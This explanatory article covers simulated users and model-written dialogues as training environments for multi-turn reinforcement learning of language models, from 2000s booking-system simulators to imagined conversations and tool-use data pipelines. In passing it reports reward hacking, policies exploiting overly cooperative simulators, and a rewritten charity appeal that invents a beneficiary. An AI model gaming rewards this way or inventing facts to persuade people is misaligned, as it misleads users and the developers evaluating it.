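# Simulated users and synthetic dialogues as training environments for multi-turn reinforcement learning of language models

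## Conversation as a decision problem, with the user as the environment

A simulated user is a program that takes the human side of a conversation with an AI system. Developers use simulated users to train large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chat assistants, by reinforcement learning. The model tries out replies, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to give the kinds of replies that earned higher rewards. When the reward depends on how a whole conversation turns out, training can require tens of thousands of conversations, many of them with a half-trained model that is frustrating to talk to, and people cannot supply them at that rate. Instead, a second language model plays the user, or a language model writes both sides of imagined conversations and the model in training learns from the transcripts.

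Research groups were training telephone booking systems against simulated callers around 2000, before today's language models existed. They found that a system can become very good at talking to its simulator without becoming as good at talking to real people, which is still a problem.

### A customer with an unstated budget

*Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) uses the example of a travel agent to illustrate the need for whole-conversation training. A good holiday itinerary depends on the customer's budget and tastes, which the agent does not know, so a competent human agent would ask about them. The chat models of 2023 tended to offer a plausible itinerary straight away, and when Hong and colleagues prompted them to gather information first, the models asked long, overwhelming questions.

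An example with invented numbers shows where the habit comes from. Suppose the budget is low, middling or high with equal probability, and the customer accepts an itinerary only if it fits. The reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 otherwise. In single-reply training, the episode ends once the model's first reply is scored. An immediate itinerary earns 1/3 on average, while a question earns 0 because it gives the customer nothing to accept, so training favours guessing.

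If the reward instead depends on the outcome of the whole conversation, the assistant can ask for the user's budget, propose something that fits it, and earn 1. Even if a reward one turn later counts for only 0.9 of an immediate one, asking is now worth 0.9, compared with 1/3 for guessing.

A model trained on single replies can still learn to ask questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of refining chat models, scores each reply with a reward model fitted to people's ratings, and raters can give a question high marks. But as Hong and colleagues point out about an earlier information-seeking system, this relies on raters recognising a useful question. To do that, they have to estimate what the rest of the conversation would have shown.

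### States, actions and returns

The standard formalism for such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step, a system in *state* s takes an *action* a and receives a *reward* r. A *transition function* P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′. In a conversation, the state is the dialogue so far, the action is the assistant's reply, and the transition appends the user's next turn. A *policy* π(a | s), in this case the language model being trained, gives the probability of each reply in each state. A *rollout* is one conversation between the current policy and a simulated user.

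A decision process is "Markov" if the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. Using the entire transcript as the state largely meets this requirement, because it preserves everything said earlier. The transcript omits what the user never said, a limitation discussed below.

The aim of training is a policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of rewards over the conversation:

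R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It was 0.9 in the travel example. In many conversational tasks, every reward except the last is zero.

Researchers divide the same conversation into actions in different ways. Hong and colleagues treat each token, the word or word fragment that a language model emits at one step, as an action. The policy adds tokens to the transcript, and the other person responds only after it emits an end marker. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole reply as one action.

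A *value function* estimates the reward still to come from a given point. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the policy carries on as it is; Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and carrying on from there. The two are linked by a recurrence:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (expected V(s′))

At the start of the travel conversation, Q is 1/3 for giving an itinerary immediately. Q for asking the question is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, since the question earns no reward itself but leads to a state worth 1. A reward at the end of a conversation can thus raise the value of an earlier reply that brought no visible benefit when the assistant gave it.

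### The hidden user state

The budget is part of the *hidden user state*, meaning the user's goal, preferences, knowledge or temperament, which the policy cannot see. Hong and colleagues model it with a hidden-parameter Markov decision process, taken from robotics-style control problems. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, had in mind tasks such as swinging a series of bats, each with its own length and weight. The bats behave similarly but not identically, and a machine that has swung several should need only a few swings to learn how a new one behaves.

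Their definition is a tuple (S, A, Θ, T, R, γ, P_Θ), where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, R the reward function and γ the discount factor. Θ is the set of possible hidden parameters, and P_Θ is a probability distribution over them. Each new task begins with a draw of one parameter θ from P_Θ, and θ stays fixed until the task ends. The transition function T(s′ | s, a, θ) depends on θ. Hong and colleagues write z for the hidden parameter and let it affect the reward as well as the transitions. In the travel example, the reward has to depend on z because the same itinerary suits one customer and not another.

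This is a special case of the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the hidden part of the world may itself change from step to step. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris make two stronger assumptions. Given θ, the task is an ordinary Markov decision process, and θ does not move. All the uncertainty is then about one fixed thing, and every user turn is evidence about it. Writing b(z) for the probability that the hidden state is z, Bayes' rule gives the update after each exchange:

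b(z | s′) ∝ b(z | s) · P(s′ | s, a, z)

The assistant starts by assigning probability 1/3 to each budget. If the customer mentions usually staying in hostels, the low budget becomes more probable. The formula also implies that a question is worth asking only if customers with different z answer it differently. "Are you looking forward to your trip?", for example, leaves b unchanged. A language model does not carry out this calculation explicitly, and Hong and colleagues rely on the model to infer z implicitly from the transcript.

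A fixed z is a simplification, and perhaps a serious one. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006), in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*, criticised the simulators of their day for the same assumption. In their example, a traveller begins with a vague wish for a cheap flight from London to Madrid at Christmas and settles the dates along the way. A mention of a frequent-flyer programme brings out a preference for one airline. The traveller wants a window seat until an aisle seat turns out to be much cheaper. Some of these changes happen because of what the system said. The formalism can accommodate them only if z represents something more stable than the current request, such as how the traveller trades money against comfort.

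### Whoever plays the user sets the transitions

In a conversation without databases or other tools, the user's next turn is the only unknown once the policy has chosen its reply, so P(s′ | s, a, z) describes only the user. Suh and colleagues state explicitly that the user, human or simulated, is the environment's transition function. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places this idea in a wider class. It surveys "text world models", which take a state and a candidate action and return a text describing what comes next, such as a user's reply, a web page or the output of a computer terminal.

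A policy trained on simulated users can do worse than guessing when real users respond differently. In the travel example, suppose everything stays the same except that only a share q of customers answer the question about budget, and the rest find it intrusive and leave. Asking is now worth 0.9q, which beats guessing only when q is above 0.37. If the simulated customers always answer, the policy learns to ask every time and scores 0.9 in training. But if only 30% of real customers answer, the same policy earns 0.27, less than the 1/3 it would have earned by guessing. This problem can't be detected from the training rewards, because they all come from interactions with the simulator.

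A simulated user should match the variety of real users' behaviour as well as the average. Suh and colleagues argue that a language model only prompted to act as a user gives predictable replies, which makes the transition function almost deterministic, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and lose patience.

### Offline and online learning

*Offline* learning uses a fixed set of conversations in which another speaker, human or machine, produced the assistant's turns. The learner breaks each conversation into steps (s, a, s′, r) and fits a value function or a policy to them. Imagined conversations are usually used for offline learning. *Online* learning uses new conversations produced by the current policy, so it needs a user to respond to the policy.

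The argument for online learning is old. Schatzmann and colleagues observed in their survey that the annotated collections of their time held around 1,000 dialogues, while one research group was working with a space of about 10⁸⁷ dialogue states. A learner limited to a fixed collection cannot find out what happens after an action that nobody in the collection took, and the collection may not contain the best policy. Hong and colleagues object to online learning because of the computation needed to keep generating new conversations and because of reward hacking, in which the learner gains reward in ways the designer did not intend.

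A comparison outside dialogue gives some idea of how online and offline training differ. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared two ways of training a language model on its own correct answers to mathematics problems. The offline version used answers from the initial model, while the online version used answers from the current model. They performed about equally at first, when the current model was still close to the initial one, but the online version was clearly ahead later. A rule could check those answers, whereas in dialogue the user limits how informative new conversations can be.

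### Group Relative Policy Optimization

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the online algorithm that Suh and colleagues use for their assistants. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a value function alongside the policy, typically a second network of comparable size, to estimate how well an output ought to have done. GRPO does without it. The algorithm samples a group of outputs from the same starting point and measures each against the group:

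Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Aᵢ is the *advantage* of output i. For example, four rollouts might begin from the same travel request and hidden budget, and a judge (a separate language model that scores conversations) might give them 8, 6, 6 and 4. The mean is 6 and the deviations are 2, 0, 0 and −2. Their squares average 2, so the standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, and the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the policy's tokens more probable in the first rollout and less probable in the last. The middle two contribute nothing to this change. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in one update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

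In this basic form, every token in an output receives the same advantage. If a rollout has a good question early and a clumsy remark later, both receive the same credit, and only comparing many rollouts can distinguish their effects.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the differences between scores, so 6.1, 6, 6 and 5.9 yield exactly the same advantages as 8, 6, 6 and 4. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards groups whose members hardly differ. Some researchers propose leaving out the division, but this gives less weight to hard problems that may be valuable to learn from, where almost every attempt fails and a few succeed. In conversation, a difference of 0.1 between rollouts may be just noise from the judge or the simulated user.

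### Simulated users before large language models

The early simulators exchanged coded acts with the booking system instead of sentences, so "I want to go to London" became a triple such as provide-info, destination, London. The first simulators followed fixed rules. According to a survey by Schatzmann and colleagues, Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed a statistical alternative in 1997, the bigram model, which chooses each user act with a probability that depends only on the system's last act. Researchers could estimate these probabilities from counts in recorded dialogues. But the model did not keep track of earlier turns, so a simulated user could ask to fly from New York to New York.

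Later models added structure. Levin and colleagues allowed only sensible pairs of system act and user response. Scheffler and Young gave the simulated caller an explicit, fixed goal, which required mapping out every possible path through the dialogue by hand. Pietquin made the probabilities in Levin's model depend on a simple record of the caller's goal and memory. The goal in these models is an early form of the hidden user state.

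Groups that trained a policy with such a simulator then tested it with the same one, and the policy beat the hand-written systems. In 2005 Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, examined how far that result could be trusted. They fitted three simulators (bigram, Levin and Pietquin) to one collection of 697 recorded dialogues between 97 people and four hand-written travel-booking systems. They then used each simulator to train a policy to book a one-way flight, which meant filling four slots: origin, destination, date and time. Each slot could be unknown, known or confirmed, which makes 3⁴ = 81 states, and the system had 256 possible actions. The reward was −1 for every system action and +20 for a booking with all four slots filled and confirmed. They trained each policy for 100,000 cycles of Q-learning, which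 keeps a table of Q values and corrects an entry after every exchange, and found that ten times as many cycles made no difference.

For evaluation, the researchers used a slightly different score, which gave 25 points for each slot filled and 25 more for each slot confirmed, and subtracted one point per system action. In the customary test, which runs each policy against its own simulator, all three policies beat the four hand-written systems. Even the bigram policy averaged 129.9, compared with 108.2 for the best hand-written system.

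They then tested each policy against the other simulators. All three policies scored about the same against the bigram simulator, but the bigram policy fell to 62.9 against the Pietquin simulator, well below the good hand-written systems. It did badly because of how it confirmed what it had heard. A booking system can confirm a detail explicitly ("Your destination is New York, is that correct?") or implicitly, by working it into its next utterance. In many states the bigram policy confirmed implicitly and did nothing else. The bigram simulator replied to this because, in the recordings, a user turn often followed an utterance containing an implicit confirmation. Those utterances had usually asked something else as well, but the bigram model could not distinguish them from bare confirmations. The Levin and Pietquin simulators seldom replied to a bare implicit confirmation, so the policy spent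 many turns waiting and lost a point for each.

Policies trained with the Levin and Pietquin simulators did well against the bigram simulator, and Schatzmann and colleagues concluded that a policy trained with a good simulator carries over to other simulators. However, every policy did well against the bigram simulator, so it was a lenient test.

Swapping simulators could not expose a more serious fault. All three policies opened by asking for all four slots at once. On average they requested over 90% of the unknown slots in each state, compared with 24% to 43% for the hand-written systems. Real callers asked for so much at once would probably hang up or give answers that the speech recogniser garbled. None of the three simulators reproduced either problem, so the tactic worked against each of them, and the researchers attributed the good scores at least partly to this excessive cooperation.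 A *cross-simulator test*, in which a policy is tested against a simulated user that it did not train with, catches only the faults that the simulators do not share.

The study involved no new trials with people. Instead, the researchers checked, in 643 of the recorded dialogues, whether the system scored higher when it had behaved more like a learned policy. The correlation was 0.28 for the Pietquin policy, 0.21 for Levin and 0.16 for bigram, though the bigram correlation was not statistically significant. The ranking agrees with the cross-simulator results, but the correlations are weak, and they provide little evidence about the opening barrage because no system in the recordings had tried it.

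Two years later, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues ran a trial with people in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*. Their simulated user had a goal and an *agenda*, a stack of things still to say. A user looking for a central bar that serves beer starts with those constraints at the top of the stack, followed by requests for the name, address and phone number, and then a goodbye. If the system mishears and offers a wine bar while asking about price, the user puts a correction on top of the answer about price, and so says "No, beer please!" first. The researchers set the simulated user's probabilities by hand, without any dialogue data, and trained a policy on about 60,000 simulated dialogues.

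Forty people then held 160 conversations with the resulting system about a fictitious town. In 145 of these (90.6%), the system recommended a venue that met all the requirements, even though the speech recogniser got nearly 30% of the words wrong. So a crude simulator can produce a policy that works for real users, at least in a narrow task. It is hard to tell how much of the success came from the training, since the paper reports no other policy in the same trial, and Schatzmann and colleagues cautioned that their policy was not necessarily optimal. The follow-up paper *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda* described fitting the agenda model to real dialogues as an important next step.

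Neural networks later replaced probabilities estimated from counts or set by hand, first for predicting the user's next act and eventually for writing the user's words. When a large language model plays the user, the designer no longer has to list slots and acts in advance, because a written instruction is enough for almost any subject. Suh and colleagues report that language models prompted to play users still tend to be too cooperative and to write in too organised a way.

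## How a language model writes imagined conversations for training

Offline learning needs a fixed set of conversations with rewards, but for many tasks nobody has recorded one. In 2023 Hong and colleagues proposed having a language model write the conversations. Their *imagination engine* takes a description of the task and produces complete dialogues, each with a user, an agent and an outcome. Later methods start from conversations between real people, or plan each dialogue in detail before a model writes it.

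### The three steps of the imagination engine

One of Hong and colleagues' tasks was the travel agency described earlier, where the agent has to recommend an activity the customer will enjoy from a list of 18. The activities fall into six categories, such as food, shopping and nature. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, carried out all three steps.

In the *reasoning step*, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to list personas that a travel agent would have to adapt to. It returned five: an adventurer, an indecisive traveller who finds broad questions overwhelming, a budget-conscious traveller, a luxury seeker and a family planner. A hidden user state z combines one of these personas with the activities the customer likes. The designers therefore don't have to work out how customers differ.

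In the *imagination step*, a program draws a hidden state and an outcome label r, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It inserts both into a prompt template, and the model writes the whole dialogue τ at once:

τ ~ P(· | task, description of z, r)

In the paper's worked example, the customer is budget-conscious and likes food tours, and the label is "failure". The prompt specifies a dialogue in which the agent asks questions to learn the customer's tastes but settles on an activity the customer dislikes.

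GPT-3.5 drafted a conversation in which a customer wants to visit Europe and mentions food tours when the agent asks about activities. The agent suggests Italy, where the customer has already been, and then a $1,000 tour of Spain, which is too expensive. When the customer asks for other options, the agent offers a $150 package in Paris. The customer says this is within budget and thanks the agent. This successful recommendation contradicts the draft's label, which would have led a learner to record a reward of 0.

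In the *critique step*, the same model rewrites its draft. The rewrite should generally have the user reveal the hidden state only gradually and end in a mood that fits the label. For the travel dialogue, the prompt specified an ending in which the agent fails and the customer is displeased. GPT-3.5 left everything unchanged up to the request for other options. In the new ending, the agent replies that every food tour is over budget, and the customer leaves to search elsewhere.

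The paper illustrates the other criterion with a second task, in which the agent teaches a reinforcement learning concept to someone whose background it does not know. In the draft, the student opens by saying they have a basic understanding of machine learning. GPT-3.5 only partly removed this in its revision. The student still begins by mentioning machine learning, but admits to not knowing about reinforcement learning only when the teacher asks.

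### Could and should

The method assumes that a language model can portray what people could do in a conversation even if it can't identify what a good agent should do. The conversations it writes contain both good and bad behaviour, and reinforcement learning is used to determine which behaviour leads to success.

But the engine chooses the outcome before the model writes the dialogue, so success in the data is not a consequence of anything the agent did. Suppose that half the labels are successes. Let p₁(a) be the share of successful dialogues in which the agent makes some move a, and p₀(a) the share of failed ones. By Bayes' rule, the success rate after that move is

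P(success | a) = p₁(a) / (p₁(a) + p₀(a))

Suppose half the dialogues succeed, and the model writes a question about budget into 80% of the successes and 40% of the failures. Dialogues with the question then succeed two times in three, and those without it one time in four, so the learner will favour asking. If the question appears in 60% of both, the success rate is 1/2 with or without it, and the learner has no reason to favour asking. The learner therefore recovers the language model's associations between behaviour and success. The model has to write dialogues in which good behaviour tends to succeed, though it does not have to act well as an agent itself.

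The premise doesn't hold if the imagined conversations succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's behaviour. In the travel dialogue, for example, the two versions are identical until the model makes up the price of the remaining tours, and nothing the agent asked or didn't ask affects the result.

It also fails if good moves are missing from the data. Reinforcement learning can combine a good opening from one dialogue with a good ending from another, but it cannot try out a reply that no dialogue contains. To guard against this, the template includes an instruction to have the agent ask questions, so the researchers themselves decided part of how the agent should behave. Because the prompts for both successes and failures include this instruction, the agent can probably learn more from the data about which questions to ask than about whether to ask any.

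Finally, imagined users may accept things that real people would refuse. The simulated callers of 2005, for example, went along with a system that asked for everything at once.

### LMRL-Gym's datasets and simulators

*LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) is a set of eight tasks for comparing reinforcement learning algorithms on language models. Each task has a dataset for offline learning and a simulator for testing the resulting policy or training one online. Five are text versions of games and puzzles, and three are dialogues.

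| Task | What the policy has to do | Episodes in the dataset | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Reach a goal, guided by descriptions of the surrounding walls | 1,240 | 11% |
| Text-Nav | Find stale food in a house and put it in the fridge | 2,500 | 26% |
| Wordle | Guess a five-letter word in six attempts | 1 million | 70% |
| Chess | Beat a chess engine of limited strength | 625,000 | 60% |
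| Endgames | Win from a position with few pieces left | 97,756 | 59% |
| Twenty Questions | Identify an object with yes-or-no questions | 100,000 | 31% |
| Guess My City | Identify the other player's home city with questions of any kind | 100,000 | 53% |
| Car Dealer | Sell a car, preferably at a high price | 19,000 | 53% |

Conventional programs generated the data for the games, and the researchers deliberately included poor play. In the maze data, 85% of moves are random, and each recorded path stays within one part of the maze. To get from the far side to the goal, a learner has to join pieces of different paths rather than only copy them.

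For Twenty Questions, two instances of GPT-3.5 played 1,000 games against each other. One knew the object and answered questions, while the other asked them and saw only the earlier questions and answers. Abdulhai and colleagues then fine-tuned a smaller model on each side of these games and had the two small models play the 100,000 games in the dataset. (The small model is GPT-2 Medium according to the main text but FLAN-T5-XL according to the appendix.) The answering model also serves as the simulator, so a policy learns from that model's replies and is then tested against the same model. This customary way of testing made the booking systems of 2005 look better than they were.

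The dealer task is closer to ordinary conversation. One kind of buyer loves discounts, another wants a long list of features, and a third is impatient. The three matching kinds of seller give discounts, talk at length about features, or are concise. In principle, a policy can learn to recognise the buyer and choose the right approach.

Some of the buyers behave implausibly. In one conversation in the paper, a buyer with a firm limit of $10,000 pays $15,000 after the seller states that price five times without offering an argument or a concession. An algorithm that learns from this sale will raise its estimate of how well repeating the price works.

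Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator's replies "might often deviate drastically from human behavior", and they accept less realism in return for tests that any research group can run. They wanted to find out which algorithms learn well and did not claim to measure how well the policies talk to people. They also asked 16 people to rate the naturalness of 18 conversations, half by GPT and half by a trained policy. About 44% of the ratings for GPT and 41% for the policy were in the bottom two of five grades. The set included no conversations between people, so it is unclear how much the low ratings reflect the artificial tasks, especially the guessing games.

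The benchmark also produced some evidence against the need for imagined data. In both guessing games, GPT-4 with a few examples in its prompt outscored every trained policy. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute this to the fact that GPT-3.5 wrote the conversations the simulator is based on. If a prompted model can already play the agent's part well, there is less reason to use it only to write training conversations.

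### Rewriting weak turns in hindsight

A language model may not write many good examples of tasks at which even skilled people often fail. Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, studied two such tasks, counselling people in distress and persuading people to donate up to $2 to a children's charity. Their method requires less skill from the model than the imagination engine does. A model that cannot plan a persuasive conversation may still be able to read a finished one and identify where it went wrong.

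One method started from 1,053 counselling dialogues and 1,017 charity dialogues between real people. GPT-3.5 identified three replies in each complete dialogue that the counsellor or charity worker could have improved, and wrote a replacement for each. A program picked one of the three at random, cut the dialogue off at that point and inserted the new reply. A second model, the *forward model*, then wrote the rest of the conversation for both speakers. Another prompted model estimated the reward. Repeating this expanded the original data fivefold.

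In one counselling dialogue, a teenager complains about pressure from parents over school, and the counsellor answers that the parents surely want what is best. GPT-3.5 flagged this answer as possibly invalidating the teenager's feelings and suggested acknowledging the pressure and asking how it feels. The forward model can then continue the dialogue from that suggestion, producing a conversation that never took place.

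Hong, Lin and colleagues first considered using language models without fine-tuning as the forward model, but many gave overly agreeable and formal replies, which made the new endings too positive. They therefore fine-tuned a model on the human dialogues. It still tended to respond like an average user, so they trained a second version on the quarter of dialogues with the lowest rewards and sometimes used it to represent people who are hard to win over.

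Hindsight can lead to unjustified replies when the user has a hidden state. In the travel example, the full conversation reveals that the customer's budget is low. A model given all of it might generate a reply that proposes the cheap itinerary straight away instead of asking about budget, even though the agent had no grounds for that choice at the time. The forward model reduces this problem because it is given only the conversation up to the new reply. If nothing so far indicates a low budget, the customer in the continuation may want something else.

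A harder problem is that the forward model learned from conversations in which people answered ordinary charity workers and counsellors. It now has to predict how people would react to replies in the style of GPT-3.5, which may be quite unlike anything in its training data. Some replacement replies also add new facts. In one, the charity worker describes a Syrian boy named Ahmad, apparently invented to make the appeal more specific, who can attend school thanks to donors. A policy trained on such replies could learn to make up beneficiaries.

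### Planned dialogues for agents that use tools

*Tools* are functions that an agent calls with specific arguments, such as the number of a ticket to look up. Invented facts are easier to detect when an agent uses them, because each argument should come from the user or an earlier tool result. Several pipelines from 2025 and 2026 generate conversations for training such agents, and most of their quality control concerns these calls.

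In *ToolWeave*, Khandelwal, Punnavajhala and colleagues (2026) object to writing a whole dialogue in one pass because the model tends to fill in tool arguments that nobody supplied. Their pipeline generates a set of tools, chains some of them together, and has a model write a user goal for each chain. A judge scores how well each goal fits its chain, and the pipeline discards poor matches. A planner then marks every argument as coming from the user or from earlier in the conversation. If the user's first request leaves out something necessary, the plan includes a clarifying question. Separate models write the turns after the plan is complete.

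In samples of 200 dialogues per dataset, 80% of ToolWeave's dialogues had no invented content, compared with 46.5% for the earlier pipeline ToolDial and 16.5% for the researchers' reimplementation of ToolFlow, another earlier pipeline. The other 20% of ToolWeave's dialogues all had wrong argument values, such as a payment of $201.40 entered as 20140. Only 4.5% of ToolDial's dialogues had this problem, so planning did not reduce every kind of error.

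The plan seems to matter for training too. Khandelwal and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to imitate the dialogues, and it scored 19.9% on a test of multi-turn tool use. When fine-tuned on dialogues from a coarser planner, the model scored 7.5%, lower than the 9.3% it scored before fine-tuning.

Other pipelines place their checks at different points:

- *LoopTool* (2025) first applies rules to the syntax, types and completeness of tool calls. A judge model then checks whether each call makes sense in context and serves the user's intent. Only dialogues that pass both checks enter the dataset.
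- *FABRIC* (2025) validates arguments and consults a judge at every turn, and the verdict determines whether the conversation continues.
- *CoVe* (2026) starts from explicit constraints on the task, so that a program can verify the outcome without a judge's opinion.
- *EnvFactory* (2026) writes requests that are ambiguous or leave things implicit, has an agent and a simulated user work through them in a test environment, and removes redundant tool calls and unnecessary exchanges with the user.

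The last filter needs care in a dataset meant to teach information gathering, because a question that looks unnecessary once the answer is known may still have been sensible to ask.

These checks are more reliable for judging whether a conversation is correct than whether a real person might have taken part in it. In *LoopTool*, for instance, a dialogue runs to a preset length, whereas real users leave when they are satisfied or fed up. This may matter less when the synthetic dialogues are only a first stage, as in *MUA-RL* (2025), which uses them to teach a model the basics of tool use before reinforcement learning.

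### Coverage, diversity and early disclosure

*Coverage* is the range of users, situations and agent moves in the data. If the travel task pairs each of the five personas with each of the 18 activities, there are 90 hidden states, or 180 combinations with the outcome label. Hong and colleagues generated 50,000 dialogues for the task, about 280 per combination. But the personas are only those that GPT-3.5 listed, and a dialogue labeled as a failure does not necessarily include a difficult customer. When the researchers examined the data, they found that ambiguous and dissatisfied users were not well represented.

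Hindsight regeneration instead starts from about a thousand real conversations per task, which include user refusals that a model might not have generated. Rewriting these conversations adds new moves by the agent. Hong, Lin and colleagues report that policies trained on dialogues written from scratch were worse at recovering from a negative response. However, the method needs existing human conversations, a requirement the imagination engine was meant to avoid.

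Large datasets are not necessarily diverse. The 100,000 games of Twenty Questions began with 1,000 games about 158 objects, roughly six per object, and small models generated the rest by imitating only those games. In the imagination engine, dialogues with the same hidden state and label differ only because they are sampled randomly from the same prompt. Khandelwal and colleagues promote diversity more directly. For simple chains of tools, they select goals that score well and are unlike those already selected, and they later reword the user's turns and insert tool failures.

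The methods also deal differently with *early disclosure*, the tendency of imagined users to reveal their hidden state before anyone asks. The imagination engine tries to remove such disclosures afterwards. Guess My City instructs the answering player not to name the city or country. ToolWeave's plan sets when users disclose information, but they always supply what the agent requests, so the data include no users who leave because they find a question intrusive. *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale* (2026) uses a separate user simulator that makes requests and gives feedback gradually.

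Using separate models can also prevent a less obvious leak. When one model writes both sides, it has access to the hidden state while writing the agent's lines. It might have the agent open with a cheap itinerary only when the customer's budget is low. That opening would then succeed every time in the data, but one time in three with real customers, as in the earlier example. A critique that edits only the user's lines doesn't fix this error, so the data still trains the learner to guess.

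## Learning a policy offline from imagined conversations

An imagined dialogue has one label for the whole conversation, but a policy must choose replies one at a time. Offline value learning uses the label to estimate the value of each reply. Hong and colleagues tried this in 2023 on dialogues from their imagination engine, and several groups have since changed the data, the learner or both.

### From a transcript to training examples

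Hong and colleagues split each dialogue into tuples (s, a, s′, r). Suppose a customer asks for something to do and the dialogue's label is 1. With whole replies as actions, it yields two tuples:

| State s | Action a | Next state s′ | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's request | "What is your budget?" | The request, the question and the answer "About $100" | 0 |
| Everything up to "About $100" | "How about an $80 food tour?" | The full dialogue, ending with the customer's acceptance | 1 |

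Hong and colleagues treat each token as an action, so they get one tuple per token, and only the last tuple of the dialogue has the label.

If the discount applies at every token, as the researchers' formalism implies, longer replies reduce the value of later rewards more. With their discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reply of 43 tokens, the average for their trained travel agent, would reduce the value of a later reward by about 35% (0.99⁴³ ≈ 0.65). A clarifying question would therefore have to improve the outcome considerably to be worth asking, especially if it were long.

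### Values, policy and pessimism

The learner fits two functions to the tuples:

Q̂ = argmin over Q of E[(r + γV̂(s′) − Q(s, a))²]

V̂ = argmin over V of E[(max over a′ of Q̂(s, a′) − V(s))²]

Minimising the first error moves Q towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and minimising the second moves V towards the value of the best available action. Repeated updates carry the final label back to earlier replies.

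To obtain a policy, Hong and colleagues multiply the base language model's probability for each action by a factor that depends on its advantage:

π(a | s) ∝ π_LM(a | s) · exp(β(Q̂(s, a) − V̂(s)))

Suppose the base model assigns probability 0.8 to offering an itinerary immediately and 0.2 to asking about budget, and the learned Q values for these actions are 1/3 and 0.9. The question's probability rises to 0.71 with β = 4 and stays at 0.2 with β = 0. V̂ is the same for both actions, so it cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

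Offline learning goes wrong if it takes the maximum over every possible reply a′. Most replies never occur in the data, so Q̂ must extrapolate their values, and some estimates will be far too high. The maximum selects these overestimates, and the updates carry the error back to earlier turns. An offline learner can't correct the error by testing the overrated replies, so it needs *pessimism*, meaning low estimates for actions that the data do not support.

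Hong and colleagues used Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL), which Snell and colleagues introduced in 2022. ILQL replaces the maximum with an *expectile*, a lopsided average over the actions in the data. The squared error has weight τ when V̂ is below Q̂ and 1 − τ when it is above. Hong and colleagues set τ to 0.8. If the data contain equal numbers of guesses worth 1/3 and questions worth 0.9, V̂ settles at about 0.79, compared with a plain average of 0.62. The estimate is therefore closer to the value of the better action, without relying on actions absent from the data.

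### Recombining parts of dialogues

Imitation learning, or *behavioural cloning*, trains a model to reproduce the agent's turns. *Filtered* cloning uses only the successful dialogues. Either method can miss a strategy whose steps appear in the data but never together in one dialogue.

For example, an agent might be trained on two imagined dialogues with a customer on a low budget. In the first, the agent asks about the budget, hears that it is low, recommends a luxury tour anyway and fails to make a sale. In the second, the agent opens with the luxury tour, the customer objects to the price, and the agent sells them a cheap food tour instead. Filtered cloning discards the failed dialogue, including its good question, and learns to open with the luxury tour. A value learner can learn from the successful dialogue that offering a cheap tour works well once the agent knows the budget is low.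 It can then assign a high value to asking about the budget. The resulting policy asks about the budget and then offers the cheap tour, a sequence that appears in neither dialogue.

This is called *trajectory stitching*, which Abdulhai and colleagues describe as learning from the good actions in failed attempts while avoiding the bad actions in successful ones. It is straightforward in a maze, where two paths can cross at the same square. But two conversations almost never produce the same transcript, so the network can combine parts of them only if it recognises that a low budget means much the same thing whether the customer mentioned it in an answer or a complaint.

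Hong and colleagues expected cloning and reinforcement learning to perform similarly in ordinary conversations. They expected reinforcement learning to do better when a user behaves in a way that no single imagined dialogue covers.

### The 2023 experiments

The researchers trained GPT-2, a much smaller and older model than GPT-3.5, on 50,000 imagined dialogues for each of the travel and teaching tasks. The teaching task covered five reinforcement learning concepts. Training took less than three days on a single GPU.

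Twelve people talked to the trained policy and to GPT-3.5 itself, three times each per task, in random order and without knowing which was which. The prompt for GPT-3.5 described the task and told it to gather information about the user. Participants then rated both agents from 1 to 5 (means with standard errors):

| Criterion | Teaching: GPT-3.5 | Teaching: trained GPT-2 | Travel: GPT-3.5 | Travel: trained GPT-2 |
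|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accomplished the task | 3.4 ± 0.21 | 4.3 ± 0.18 | 3.8 ± 0.21 | 4.1 ± 0.11 |
| Realistic and natural | 2.3 ± 0.23 | 3.8 ± 0.11 | 2.9 ± 0.19 | 3.7 ± 0.10 |
| Asked useful questions | 3.3 ± 0.33 | 4.0 ± 0.13 | 2.9 ± 0.12 | 4.0 ± 0.13 |
| Overall satisfaction | 2.4 ± 0.14 | 4.2 ± 0.08 | 3.5 ± 0.16 | 4.1 ± 0.11 |

Twelve people are enough to detect a large difference in how a conversation feels, such as the 1.8-point gap in satisfaction with the teaching, but too few to settle whether the trained policy was better at the travel task. The gap there was 0.3 points, about 1.3 standard errors if the two sets of ratings are treated as independent. The study also measured only opinions, so we don't know whether the students understood the concepts any better afterwards.

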